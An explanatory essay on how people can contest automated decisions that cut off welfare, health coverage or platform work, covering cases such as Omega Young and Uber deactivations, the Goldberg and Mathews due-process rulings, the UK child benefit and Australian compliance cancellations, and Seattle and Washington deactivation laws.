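# Contesting automated decisions that take away benefits or work

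## How automated decisions cut off an income, and the steps for contesting one

Governments use software to decide, or to help officials decide, who qualifies for welfare payments, health coverage, unemployment insurance and disability support. Ride-hailing and delivery companies use it to decide who can keep working through their apps. A wrong decision can suddenly end a household's income. *Contestability* is a person's practical ability to challenge a decision and have it changed if it is wrong, which someone with a legal right of appeal may still lack.

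Gregory Hardin had driven for Uber for about two years, with high ratings by his own account, when he bought a new iPhone and logged in from it. He says Uber flagged his account as logged in on another device and deactivated it two weeks after he bought the phone (Walk-Morris, 2026, *Rideshare Drivers Want a Fair Hearing Before Losing Their Jobs*). *Deactivation* means that a platform suspends or permanently closes a worker's account, which ends the worker's access to jobs. POWER Orlando's republication of the article, *Rideshare drivers want a fair hearing before losing their jobs* (2026), reports that Hardin wrote a long appeal and emailed the company repeatedly, without success. An Uber spokesperson replied that people review every appeal, describing the company's general practice rather than Hardin's case.

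In the fall of 2008, Omega Young, who lived in Indiana and had ovarian cancer, got a letter telling her to recertify for Medicaid, the US public health insurance program for people with low incomes or disabilities. She called her local office to say that she was in the hospital and could not make the recertification appointment. Indiana cut her off anyway, for "failure to cooperate." She also lost her food stamps and her free rides to medical appointments, and could not pay her rent. She died on March 1, 2009, and her appeal succeeded the next day. The author Virginia Eubanks gave this account in an interview for NPR's *'Automating Inequality'*.

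Young had called, as anyone would think to do, but the information never reached the electronic system, according to New America's *Dismantling the Digital Poorhouse*. Indiana had replaced about 1,500 local caseworkers with online forms and regional call centers, Eubanks told NPR, and in the first three years it issued a million denials, 54 percent more than in the previous three. The state's rate of wrongful denials tripled, according to Privacy International's *Review of Automating Inequality*, and Indiana eventually ended its contract with IBM, which had designed the system.

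Young and Hardin had very different legal rights. Because a state made the decision against Young, she was entitled to *due process*, the US constitutional rule that government may not take life, liberty or property without fair procedure, which includes at least notice and a chance to be heard. A benefit that a person qualifies for under law counts as property under this rule, and lawyers call the person's claim to it a *property interest*. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that welfare recipients must get a hearing before their payments stop. For other benefits, courts decide how much procedure is required by weighing the interests involved, under what is known as the Mathews test. Hardin was dealing with a private company, which the due process rule does not bind, so his rights came from Uber's terms and any laws his state's legislature had passed. Young's rights were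 much stronger than his, but they did not help her.

### What there is to contest in each kind of system

*Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024), the record of a workshop on government AI, lists the main ways an automated decision can go wrong. The developers may have trained the system on bad data. The software may not reflect the law it is supposed to apply. The data about the individual may be false, incomplete or irrelevant. An official may misread the system's recommendation. Or the tool may rely on probabilities, and so produce some errors even when no one makes a mistake. Which of these a person has to show depends largely on the kind of system.

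**Coded eligibility rules** are the simplest kind. Programmers translate a statute into instructions, and the software applies them to the facts on file. Marie Noon, a disabled woman in Michigan, applied for Medicaid in August 2025 under a program for disabled adults who work. For some people with disabilities, Medicaid counts only half of what they earn. KFF Health News' *A Deloitte-Run System Denied Medicaid Benefits for Michigan's Disabled* reports that the state's system did not register her as disabled. Her lawyer believes that it therefore used the wrong income formula and put her over the limit. Michigan and Deloitte, the consulting firm that runs the system, deny any systemic problem. The coded rule itself can also be wrong. Calo and Citron's *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) describes how Colorado's benefits system ended Medicaid for breast cancer patients based on income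 and asset limits that no federal or state law authorized. In principle such errors are the easiest to prove, because anyone with the facts can work out the right answer from the statute. A caseworker may enter the facts and notice a bad result, but the software can also decide a claim alone. According to PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026), Kansas now leaves some unemployment claims to "auto-adjudication," while its staff concentrate on cases that need human judgment.

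**Data matching** compares records from different databases to flag people who may not qualify. A flagged person can usually answer that the record is someone else's or out of date, but finding out which record caused the flag is difficult. Calo and Citron give the example of the federal No Fly List, whose matching program could not tell similar names apart and flagged military veterans and toddlers, while the government refused to say whether a given person was on the list. A 1988 federal statute on computer matching bars agencies from cutting off someone's benefits on a match alone. Someone at the agency must first verify the match and let the person respond. The Contrarian's *The Algorithm Said No*, an opinion piece, argues that such rules are enforced only when somebody sues. Hardin's flag seems to have come from a similar comparison, between one device and another, though his account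 does not explain how Uber's check works.

**Statistical formulas** turn answers about a person into a quantity, such as weekly hours of home care. People may still gather the answers, but their judgment no longer determines how much help someone gets. Arkansas had relied on nurses who visited disabled residents at home to assess their needs. In 2016 it began using an algorithm instead, which reduced one amputee's care because he had "no foot problems." Idaho used a budget tool for the same purpose, and both states ended up in court. A claimant can correct a wrong answer on the form, but that may not help much, because the dispute is often over whether the formula measures what the law promises. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* argues that if the legal standard is medical necessity, a claimant must be free to prove it with facts that the formula leaves out.

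**Machine-learned risk or fraud scores** come from programs that find patterns in past cases and use them to rate new ones. A score can mislead even when every fact in the file is true, because it reflects how similar-looking cases have tended to turn out. So arguing with the score does little for the person, who has to prove the underlying point, such as that the claim is honest or that the face in the photograph is theirs. KQED's *Uber Drivers Rally Outside Company's San Jose Facility to Protest Unfair Deactivations* reports that drivers can lose access when facial recognition software fails to match them to the identity document on file. Agencies tend to present scores as leads for staff to follow up, but the number of cases can make that implausible. Staff could not have read every file when a fraud detection system at California's employment department, whatever its mix of fixed rules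 and learned patterns, paused benefits for 600,000 people between Christmas and New Year's in 2020 (Johnson, *California Admits Using High-Risk AI*).

**Language models**, the newest of these systems, can draft both a decision and its reasons. Johnson reports that courts in Los Angeles and Riverside counties have begun testing a tool that drafts orders and research memos. A claimant can check a drafted decision against the file, as with any written ruling. It is harder to check whether the official who signed it thought independently, or whether the model would give the same answer again. Landau and colleagues treat this repeatability as a condition of contestability, requiring that the same inputs produce the same outputs at the time of the challenge. Officials usually promise that a person remains in charge. The Department of Veterans Affairs says that AI will not replace its human claims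 processors, Robles (2026) reports in *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say*, although a member of Congress said that some employees find the department's claims technologies producing incorrect information.

A person's presence somewhere in the process is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that a person made the decision. California's disclosure law sensibly covers systems that "assist or replace" human discretion, because an official who always accepts the output has in effect been replaced. Even with that definition, state agencies reported no high-risk systems in 2025. A year later they reported six, some of which they had been using for years.

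### The steps of a challenge

A successful challenge has six steps: the person gets notice of the decision, learns the reasons for it, sees the evidence, presents their side at a hearing, receives a decision from someone independent of the original one, and obtains a remedy. Most of these steps are long established in law. Eubanks's *Automating Inequality* lists what *Goldberg* guarantees to welfare recipients: timely and adequate notice, disclosure of the opposing evidence, an impartial decision-maker, the chance to cross-examine witnesses, and the right to bring a lawyer. Her list doesn't include a remedy, but Young's case shows that one is needed.

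The steps depend on each other, so a failure at one can make the rest useless. DiJuana Davis, a mother of five in Tennessee, never received proper notice. When the state launched a new eligibility system in 2019, the software filled in an address where she had never lived, and the paperwork went there. Any hearing Tennessee offered was no use to her because she did not know she needed one. She later found out that her family's Medicaid coverage was gone, and the hospital canceled her planned procedures. KFF Health News reports that she was uninsured for nearly two months.

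Even when a notice arrives, it may give no usable reason. The person then has to guess what to rebut, and may send proof of insurance when the company doubts the license. Drivers told KQED that they often receive vague or boilerplate notices. A drivers' organization has sued Uber, alleging that it terminated thousands of people with little or no explanation and no adequate appeal, according to the Miami Herald's *New lawsuit alleges Uber is violating drivers' rights*. In Washington State, a rideshare company must state in writing the reason for a deactivation and the internal policy that the driver violated, according to the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Driver Resource Center and Deactivation Protections*. Unless the deactivation is permanent, the company must also say what the driver can do to reverse it.

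To contest a decision, a person needs the evidence behind it as well as the reason for it. Noon's denial said that she earned too much, but to answer that, she or her lawyer had to find out which income formula the state had used. Calo and Citron note that older benefits systems often kept no audit trail that would let anyone reconstruct a decision, and Lawfare adds that agencies and vendors sometimes treat how the systems work as a trade secret.

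People may get a chance to give their side only after they lose their income, or may never reach anyone who will listen. Uber and Lyft deactivate a driver's account when they receive a safety report and investigate afterward, according to Capital & Main's *Striking Back*, so the driver is out of work before anyone has asked for their side. Lyft says it calls the driver as part of its investigation. Texas wrongly denied food stamps and Medicaid to Robert Austin and his young daughter while he was living in his car with her in El Paso, and he could not reach a human who could explain the decision, according to The Contrarian.

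Someone then has to decide the appeal. *Human review* means that a person with the authority and information to change an automated decision re-examines it. A reviewer who sees only the original flag, or who defers to it out of habit, does not meet that definition. Psychologists call this habit *automation bias*. Uber says that people review every appeal, but that assurance does not establish what those people can see or overrule. Drivers who spoke to Capital & Main wanted an independent body to run the appeals.

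Winning reinstatement does not replace the fares drivers lost during the days or weeks they were locked out. ABC7 Chicago's *Uber deactivation blunder* reports that Uber conceded it had mistaken a Chicago-area driver's valid paper license for a fraudulent one, apologized and let her back on. An organizer told the station that many of these drivers are working for rent money they need "tomorrow, or today even."

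Losses at each step add up quickly. If each of the six steps works for nine in ten of the wrongly treated people who reach it, about 53 percent of those who start will get a remedy (0.9⁶). If each step works for eight in ten, the share drops to about 26 percent. These rates are hypothetical, and the results are too optimistic because they leave out people who give up. Noon, a former bank manager who calls herself tech-savvy, wanted to quit several times.

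KFF Health News found that lawyers at the Florida Health Justice Project often get coverage restored without the formal steps by writing directly to the state agency's general counsel. Most Floridians do not know this is possible.

### Correcting one case and finding a common fault

A challenge can correct one person's case and reveal a fault that affects many other people. Landau and colleagues value contestability for both reasons. They advise agencies to track the number and nature of challenges, because a high rate may point to a flaw in the system. But correcting one person's case does not necessarily reveal a wider fault, so individual appeals cannot be assumed to provide oversight.

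Noon's case is a reason not to assume that correcting one decision fixes the system that made it. Michigan approved her coverage in January 2026, after months of appeals. Her lawyer, Anastassia Kolosova, still could not get a meeting with state officials about what had gone wrong, and was hearing of two or three similar denials a month. If the state has fixed the underlying problem, it has not told her.

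In Michigan, a complaint about a pattern of decisions changed the system without anyone having to win an appeal. In September 2024 a lobbyist for the state's mental health providers wrote to a senior state official that the system was moving disabled people into Plan First, a limited program covering family planning and sexual health. By January 2025 the state had changed the software so that it checks every other kind of coverage before Plan First. Michigan says the change was "not to correct system errors." But changing how the software handles new applicants does not by itself restore anything to the people it already put in the wrong program.

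The two purposes therefore need separate evidence. Judging whether appeals correct individual cases requires the *correction rate*, the share of all wrong decisions, including those nobody appealed, that are eventually put right. In Texas, federal auditors found that system errors had removed about 100,000 eligible people from Medicaid, and the number who won appeals would mean little without that total. Judging whether appeals expose faulty systems requires evidence that particular challenges led to a diagnosis and a repair, and some sign that the repair reached people who had not complained. A low number of appeals is poor evidence on either point, because a system that mails its notices to the wrong address will generate very few.

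## What hearing is owed, and whether it must come before the cut

Most people who lose a government benefit in the United States can eventually get a hearing. The courts have argued mainly about when it must happen. A *prior hearing* takes place before the benefit stops, so eligible people keep an income while officials check whether the decision is right, but the government also keeps paying some people it does not owe.

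### *Goldberg* and the means to live

Twenty New York City residents brought the lawsuits that became the US Supreme Court case *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). When they sued, no rule required officials to give notice or a hearing before cutting off their welfare. One of them, Juan DeJesus, had lost his payments for refusing drug counseling, although he said he did not use drugs. Officials restored the money the day after he filed his complaint.

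The city then adopted a procedure that required a caseworker who doubted someone's eligibility to discuss it with them first. If a supervisor agreed with the caseworker, the recipient got a letter with the reasons and had seven days to ask a higher official to review the file. The recipient could send that official a written statement but could not appear in person. If the official confirmed the decision, aid stopped at once, and a full "fair hearing" with witnesses came only afterward. State rules promised that hearing within ten working days of a request, but oral argument revealed that officials did not keep to the limit.

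New York did not dispute that due process applied to welfare, and the justices treated the payments as an entitlement rather than a favor. In a footnote they quoted the legal scholar Charles Reich, who wrote that much modern wealth consists of claims on government, such as licenses, subsidies and pensions, and that only the poor lacked effective means of enforcing theirs. Justice Hugo Black, dissenting, found it hard to call a payment someone's property when the government denies that the person qualifies for it. The majority's position makes sense only if the hearing is how to find out whether the person qualifies.

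The hearing had to come first because stopping welfare during a dispute may deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live while he waits." The justices added that someone searching for food and rent money is in a poor position to fight a bureaucracy. They accepted that prior hearings would cost more, and that the state would probably never recover what it paid to ineligible people in the meantime. But they thought the state could limit the expense by holding hearings quickly and using its staff well.

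The required hearing was less than a trial. The recipient must get timely notice with detailed reasons, and must be able to speak to the decision-maker in person, present evidence and question opposing witnesses. The recipient may bring a lawyer, but the state need not supply one. The decision-maker must be impartial, must not have taken part in the original decision, and must rely only on the legal rules and the evidence from the hearing, giving a short statement of reasons. The justices required an oral hearing because many recipients could not write well enough to argue a case on paper, and because a written statement cannot be adjusted to address the official's concerns as they emerge.

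Two limits of the ruling matter for decisions made by software. The Supreme Court left open whether a written submission would be enough when nobody disputes the facts. The ruling may therefore not settle whether a person who accepts every entry in the file and objects only to the formula can be limited to a written submission. The Court also set no notice period, although it declined to find New York's seven days too short in every case. Agencies have since specified one. *Legal Basis*, a page of the Missouri Department of Social Services' staff manual, links *Goldberg* to a rule that the state must mail written notice at least ten days before it acts.

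### *Mathews* and the written file

Black had complained that the majority was weighing interests, and that nobody could predict "tomorrow's balance." Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court weighed the interests again and held that the government could end disability benefits without first holding an evidentiary hearing.

George Eldridge had received Social Security disability benefits since 1968. These benefits go to people who have worked long enough to be insured and can no longer work, regardless of their savings. In 1972 the state agency sent him a questionnaire, collected reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and wrote to tell him it had tentatively concluded his disability was over. The letter gave reasons and offered him time to send more evidence. Eldridge replied that he had arthritis of the spine, not a strained back, and that the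 agency already had enough evidence to establish his disability. It ended his benefits anyway. He could have asked for reconsideration and then for a hearing, but he sued instead, relying on *Goldberg*. Two lower courts agreed with him, but the Supreme Court ruled against him.

The opinion set out three factors for courts to weigh:

1. the private interest that the government's action affects;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will take that interest away by mistake, and the probable value of an additional safeguard;
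3. the government's interest, including the money and administrative work that the safeguard would require.

On the private interest, the justices conceded that Eldridge's hardship could be serious, since more than a year normally passed between the cutoff and a decision after a hearing. But they reasoned that a disabled worker might have savings, a spouse's earnings or welfare to fall back on, because eligibility for disability benefits does not depend on need. Groups supporting Eldridge had submitted figures that cast doubt on this, showing that the median family of a disabled worker had $940 in liquid assets in 1965. The justices answered that the poorest disabled workers would mostly also be receiving Supplemental Security Income, a need-based program that did offer a hearing before benefits were cut.

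On the risk of error, the justices contrasted welfare cases, which often depend on whether someone is telling the truth, with disability cases, which depend mostly on doctors' reports. A doctor can make a point on paper as well as in person. Before cutting off benefits, the agency also told recipients its tentative conclusion, summarized its evidence and let a representative read the file. Beyond the diagnosis, the agency must decide whether a person of that age, education and experience could do any substantial work, but the justices thought written evidence could address that too.

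The two sides disagreed about how often the agency was wrong. Eldridge's supporters cited a reversal rate of 58.6 percent among decisions that people appealed after reconsideration. The government preferred 3.3 percent, which it got by dividing those reversals by all terminations, including those that nobody appealed. The Supreme Court treated the statistics as relevant but not controlling, partly because people could add new medical evidence during an appeal. Neither figure is the *error rate*, the share of all adverse decisions that are wrong, because the higher one covers only people who kept appealing and the lower one counts every unappealed mistake as a correct decision.

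The justices upheld the existing procedure because of the cost of changing it. If benefits continued until the hearing, nearly everyone would ask for one, and the justices warned that the expense might "come out of the pockets of the deserving."

In *Mathews*, Eldridge lost his claim to an oral hearing before his benefits were cut, but he had already received reasons, a summary of the evidence and a chance to reply, and the law guaranteed him full back pay if he won. The decision therefore did not approve cutting people off without warning. Under the Social Security Administration's *Due Process in Work Issue Cases* (2025), staff who believe that someone's work should end their disability benefits generally must still send a personalized notice and wait 15 days before acting, ten for the reply and five for the mail. The *Goldberg* requirements still apply to Supplemental Security Income,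 and someone who receives both benefits gets a separate notice for that program.

### The test as a rough inequality

The three factors fit into one line. A safeguard is due when

V × Δp > C

Here V is the value of the person's interest, Δp is the amount by which the safeguard lowers the risk of a wrongful loss, and C is the safeguard's cost to the government. The judge and economist Richard Posner similarly describes the test as minimizing the combined cost of mistakes and of the procedure for avoiding them. The justices put no numbers into the formula. They also gave "substantial weight" to officials' good-faith judgment that their procedures were fair, which is not in the formula.

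V is the hardest quantity to set. In a dispute about timing, an eligible person will eventually get the money, so V is the harm of doing without it until then. If a $3,000 payment arrives a year late and V is only the lost interest at 5 percent, V is $150, and hardly any safeguard would be worth its cost. But if the missing money leads to an eviction, the harm may be many times $3,000, and back pay will not get the apartment back. Omega Young won her Medicaid appeal in Indiana the day after she died. A court that measures V by the size of the check will undervalue a prior hearing in the cases that worried the justices in *Goldberg*.

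The formula also leaves out dignity. If a hearing would not change the outcome, Δp is zero, and so is the left side. Yet people may reasonably want to hear the accusation and answer it even when they are going to lose, and the *Goldberg* majority named the dignity of all persons among the purposes of public assistance. One could add a sum for dignity to V, but the formula provides no way to choose it.

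### One claimant and the cost of reading the code

Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that automation bias may lead a hearing officer to uphold a program's wrong decision. Expert testimony about the program's code could show the officer what went wrong, but Citron expected courts applying *Mathews* to refuse it because it would cost more than any one claimant stood to gain.

She replies that such testimony, unlike a hearing, does not have to be paid for again in every case. In *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), nine suspended students had sought full hearings. Nine hearings would have been cheap, but the Supreme Court counted the cost of giving one to every student suspended in the future. An expert, by contrast, has to find a fault in a program only once. After programmers correct it, every later claimant benefits at almost no extra cost. A court that looks at a single case therefore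 sees the whole cost of the testimony but only a tiny part of the gain.

Suppose that auditing the code costs $500,000, each claimant has $3,000 at stake, and the audit would cut the risk of a wrongful loss by 2 percentage points. The expected gain for each claimant is $3,000 × 0.02, or $60.

| Claimants affected (invented figures) | Total gain | Cost of the audit | Does the audit pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
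| 1 | $60 | $500,000 | No |
| 1,000 | $60,000 | $500,000 | No |
| 8,334 | $500,040 | $500,000 | Just |
| 50,000 | $3,000,000 | $500,000 | Yes |

The audit costs far more than it gains for one person, but its gains exceed its cost above about 8,300 cases. Many state benefits systems decide far more cases than that. Citron adds that courts should discount future gains. If the program decides 2,000 such cases a year, five years of gains are worth about $520,000 at a 5 percent discount rate, which is still slightly more than the audit costs.

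Defenders of *Mathews* can answer that the test never required a court to look at one person alone. The justices judged error by "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions," and they counted the cost of hearings across the whole disability program. For an ordinary hearing it makes no difference whether the court considers one case or all of them, because cost and gain rise together. With software it does. If F is the one-time cost of the audit, c the extra cost per case and n the number of cases, the comparison becomes

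n × V × Δp > F + n × c

Citron wanted this correction, and nothing in *Mathews* forbids it. A coding fault that affects everyone with a certain kind of income is also not a rare exception.

Class actions are a practical way to show a judge how many people a practice affects. One lawsuit can represent all of them, as in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, over Idaho's disability budget tool, and *A.M.C. v. Smith*, over Tennessee's Medicaid system. The court can then weigh the cost of experts against the whole group's losses. But a class needs lawyers willing to take the case and a judge who agrees that its members share a common problem. Someone at an ordinary benefits hearing has neither, and often has no lawyer.

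Two weaknesses in the arithmetic favor the agency. First, nobody knows Δp before the audit, and if the true improvement is half a percentage point, the audit needs more than 33,000 claimants to justify its cost. Second, the cost may recur, because a program that an expert approved last year may be wrong after the legislature amends the law. In the claimant's favor, a full audit is seldom the only safeguard. When a program applies a coded rule, an official can work out one person's entitlement by hand for a tiny fraction of $500,000. An agency that refuses the audit because of its cost still has to explain why it will not do the calculation by hand.

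### Paying while the appeal is pending

*Continued benefits* are payments or coverage that go on while an appeal is pending. They are a simpler way to meet *Goldberg* than holding a quick hearing before the cut and a full one later. The justices said that a state does not need a preliminary hearing if it keeps paying until after the full one.

The cost of paying benefits during an appeal is easy to overstate, because an agency that loses owes the money anyway and spends little more by paying it earlier. Most of the cost comes from people who appeal and lose. It is roughly the number of those people times the monthly payment times the months they wait for a decision, minus whatever the agency recovers. Continued payments may also encourage weak appeals, as the justices feared in *Mathews*.

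A wait of more than a year for a decision made the cutoff harsher for someone in Eldridge's position and made it more expensive to keep paying everyone who appealed. If the agency decides in one month instead of twelve, continued benefits cost about a twelfth as much. So when an agency objects to the expense, its own backlog may be the cause. Claimants who keep receiving benefits may also have to repay them if they lose. The disability law in *Mathews* let the government seek repayment unless the person was not at fault and recovery would be unfair.

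### Two governments that cut first

*Mathews* does not apply outside the United States, but recent experience in Britain and Australia provides evidence of what happens when a government stops payments before hearing from the recipient.

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families, who generally must live in the country. In 2024 it tried using airline data to find families who had moved abroad. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), staff first checked payroll records and dropped anyone evidently still working in Britain, which removed 12 percent of the matches. They suspended payments in the remaining 3,656 cases and found 61 percent of them ineligible. HMRC took this result as support for suspending payments immediately.

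HMRC then moved the payroll check to the end of the process, because the experienced staff it had planned to use were not available when the wider program began in August 2025 and it judged the check too complicated for temporary workers. The travel data also covered five years instead of the intended twelve months, which HMRC noticed only later. By October it had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. The letter asking for proof of residence came with the suspension, and the version for people who had traveled to the European Economic Area had 14 pages and more than 70 questions.

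The data recorded some journeys that people never took. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* describes a family who were flagged after their child's seizure at the departure gate stopped them from flying. Others flew out of Northern Ireland and came home across the land border, so the data showed them leaving but not returning.

Marks (2026), a letter to Parliament from HMRC's chief executive, gives the results as of July 27, 2026. About 14,400 of the claimants were eligible and 9,300 were not, with around 100 cases still open. Six in ten of the people whose payments HMRC had stopped were entitled to them. In Northern Ireland, nine in ten were entitled (744 of 826).

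HMRC believes that the share of people found ineligible fell after the pilot because, as calls from claimants increased, it let people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents. If so, the 14,400 may include some who should have failed. But that would not justify suspending first. Even in the pilot, 39 percent of the people HMRC suspended were not found to be ineligible. HMRC also relied on the pilot's success rate after removing a check that had helped to produce it. Under *Mathews*, the risk of error is specific to the procedure used, so an agency that removes a safeguard has to measure that risk again.

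HMRC told the National Audit Office that it had not used automated decision-making, because staff suspended the payments and judged the evidence. That is accurate, but it leaves out that staff suspended the payments before hearing from the claimant, and that the payroll check that might have contradicted the travel data now came at the end of the process.

A rough estimate suggests that HMRC could have waited for claimants to answer and still kept most of the £60 million it says the exercise saved. Child Benefit averages about £160 a month per family, going by HMRC's total spending, so paying all 9,300 ineligible claimants for one more month would have cost about £1.5 million, before any of it was recovered. Five more months, roughly long enough to reach most of the decisions against claimants, would have cost about £7.5 million. The true cost could differ, because families receive different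 amounts and some people might have delayed their replies.

Since March 2026, HMRC has given claimants a month to prove their eligibility before it stops payments, and it now checks payroll records at the start again. By late July it had opened almost 4,100 cases under the new process and closed about 650, finding the claimant ineligible in nearly half of the closed cases. It backdated payments to people whose benefit it had wrongly suspended. By April 2026 it had also paid 51 people a total of £3,200 for further financial loss or distress.

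Under Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, people looking for work must complete tasks such as job applications and appointments or risk losing their income support. According to AAP's *Welfare recipient payments were unlawfully cancelled*, legislation passed in 2022 required a human decision-maker to consider a person's circumstances before changing their payments. But the system kept canceling payments automatically. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) counts 985 unlawful cancellations, affecting 964 people, between April 2022 and July 2024. The Ombudsman's earlier report, *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, also records 45 people whose payments were canceled automatically under a different section of the same law.

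Each of the 964 people lost four weeks of income support, the required wait before payments can resume, and had to apply again. First Nations people made up 46 percent of those affected but averaged only 16 percent of the people using the employment service. About a quarter of those affected had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness, homelessness or difficulty with reading. A human decision-maker might have taken these circumstances into account, and people might have mentioned them if asked before the cut.

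Repayment took much longer than four weeks. By December 1, 2025, well over a year after the last cancellation, the government had repaid 604 people a total of A$872,964, or about A$1,445 each. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found the process unfair because people seeking more had to find old records to prove losses that the government had caused. In *Mathews*, by contrast, anyone who won automatically received full back pay, and the Court relied on this in its ruling. The case for hearing people before the cut is stronger where repayment is slow or partial.

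The Ombudsman also recommended that the government review its automatic suspension of payments to people with repeated failures, ideally to give them five days to get back in touch or explain themselves before a suspension. *Assuring integrity Targeted Compliance Framework*, from the employment department (DEWR), reports that cancellations for failing to reconnect within four weeks resumed on October 26, 2026.

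### Why none of this binds a platform

*Goldberg* and *Mathews* interpret constitutional clauses that restrain only government. The Fifth Amendment covers the federal government and the Fourteenth the states. Lawyers call this limit the *state action* requirement, and a claimant has to satisfy it before a court weighs the three factors. Gregory Hardin may have depended on his Uber income as heavily as any welfare recipient depends on a check, but a court would not weigh those factors in his case because a company closed his account.

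Due process applies when the state takes a benefit away, whoever wrote the software. Michigan cannot escape it by having Deloitte run its eligibility system, because the state still denies the coverage. Due process can also apply to private disputes when one side uses the government's power against the other. In *Mathews*, the Supreme Court cited the examples of creditors who garnish a debtor's wages and private parties who use a court order to seize disputed goods. Uber can lock a driver out without help from a court clerk or sheriff, so drivers depend on other law, such as statutes that set notice periods for platforms.

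## Statutory rights to contest, from platform work laws to European data law

Legislatures can give workers procedural protections that the US Constitution does not. A statute can require a platform to warn workers, give them a reason and let an outside decision-maker rule on the dispute. It can also limit the grounds for cutting someone off, which a right to a hearing alone does not do. American cities and states have passed such laws mainly for ride-hailing and delivery workers. The European Union regulates significant automated decisions by both governments and companies, and has added a separate law for platform work.

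### Deactivation appeals in Washington State and Seattle

Seattle's rideshare ordinance, in force from July 2021, let Uber and Lyft drivers challenge a deactivation in arbitration, with a representative. House Bill 2076, which the state legislature passed in 2022, replaced it with a statewide system. A driver and the company first try to settle the dispute informally. If they fail, a panel that includes a neutral member acceptable to both sides decides whether the company had *just cause*. In American labor arbitration, where the phrase comes from, an employer generally has to prove that the worker broke a reasonable rule and that dismissal was a proportionate response.

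Seattle passed another ordinance in 2023, this time for delivery and other app-based workers, and it took effect in January 2025. New York City adopted a rideshare law in January 2026, but a federal judge has blocked it.

| | Washington State: rideshare | Seattle: delivery and other app work | New York City: rideshare (blocked) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Drivers statewide | Workers for companies with 250 or more app-based workers, except rideshare drivers | Drivers for large companies such as Uber and Lyft |
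| Trigger | A block of three or more days in a row | Any temporary or permanent block | A deactivation |
| Notice | At the time of deactivation | 14 days before | 14 days before |
| Reviewer | The company, then a panel with a neutral member | The company, then a court | The company or a city department |
| What the company must show | Just cause | A violation, more likely than not, and a proportionate penalty | Just cause or a genuine economic reason |
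| Exceptions | No appeal over alleged assault, harassment, discrimination or fraud | Immediate cutoff for egregious misconduct, with an investigation | Immediate cutoff for fraud, account sharing or egregious misconduct |

Washington drivers have the best forum of the three groups. The Drivers Union represents them under a contract with the state, and every deactivation notice must include the union's contact details. But the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries lists disputes that drivers cannot appeal, including any "related to an allegation" of discrimination, harassment, assault or knowing fraud. The companies and the drivers' representatives can agree to add other disputes to the list.

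An accusation is therefore enough to remove the appeal, even if it is false. A driver whom a passenger falsely accuses of assault needs a neutral panel as much as anyone, but does not get one. The fraud exclusion matters most for automated decisions, because platforms use software to look for fraud. Gregory Hardin blames his deactivation on a login from a new phone. If a company treated such a login as account sharing, and account sharing as fraud, a Washington driver in his position might have no appeal. The driver could argue that buying a phone does not amount to knowing fraud, but only if someone agreed to hear the argument.

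Seattle's delivery ordinance lets a company deactivate a worker immediately over an allegation of *egregious misconduct*, which includes endangering someone's safety, making threats and intentionally causing economic harm. The company must still investigate, normally within 14 days.

In other cases the company must investigate before deactivating a worker. The Ninth Circuit's *Uber Technologies, Inc. v. City of Seattle* (2026), a federal appeals ruling on the ordinance, reprints the requirements. The company needs a written policy that workers can understand and that is "reasonably related" to safe and efficient operations. It must investigate fairly, show that the violation more likely than not occurred, apply its rules consistently and consider the worker's record before choosing deactivation. It must also give 14 days' written notice naming the violation, according to The Race to the Bottom's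 legal commentary *Ninth Circuit Upholds Seattle’s App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance*.

A company may not deactivate a worker for reasons such as declining jobs, working too few hours or talking to reporters about pay. It also may not deactivate someone solely because of aggregate customer ratings, which the city thought were highly likely to reflect racial bias. The judges noted, however, that a company may act on ratings together with the comments that customers leave. The reprinted section does not require a person to read those comments, so a company could perhaps comply by using a second piece of software to read them.

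The ordinance's weak point is enforcement. According to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance*, a worker has 90 days after the notice to use the company's internal procedure, and can sue once the company has replied or 14 days have passed. The city can check whether the company gave notice, shared its records and followed the required steps, but until June 1, 2027, it cannot investigate whether the company had a permissible reason. Until then, only a court can hold the company to its burden of proof, and a courier who has just lost an income is unlikely to hire a lawyer. Even with these limited powers, city staff had helped more than 30 workers get reactivated by March 2026, according to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance Stands Against a Challenge by Uber*.

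### Whether a duty to give reasons violates free speech

Uber and the grocery delivery company Instacart sued to block the delivery ordinance. They argued that Seattle was compelling them to speak, in violation of the First Amendment, by making them write down their deactivation policies and dictating what the policies could contain. They also argued that "reasonably related" was too vague to follow. The speech claim matters well beyond Seattle because the same argument could be made against any law that requires a company to give reasons.

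On March 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit, which covers nine western states, refused to block the ordinance while the case continues. Writing for the majority, Judge Richard Clifton reasoned that the ordinance regulates conduct, because closing a worker's account does not express an idea. Complying involves some writing, but that does not make the ordinance a speech law, just as a ban on racial discrimination in hiring is not a speech law even though it forces an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign. The companies remain free to criticize the ordinance, even in the same message that sets out their policy.

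The majority added that the ordinance would also survive as a regulation of commercial speech. Government can require a business to disclose uncontroversial facts about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to a substantial public interest and is not unduly burdensome. A company could make the required disclosures on a single web page.

Judge Mark Bennett, dissenting in part, considered drafting and publishing a policy to be speech. He pointed out that the city can already fine companies over their policies but can't fine them over unwarranted deactivations until June 2027. The majority replied that workers can already sue over any violation, and that the delay only postpones fines. Bennett also doubted that the required policy is purely factual, because a company has to judge which rules serve safety and efficiency, and those goals often conflict. He would have sent the case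 back to the trial judge. All three judges rejected the vagueness claim.

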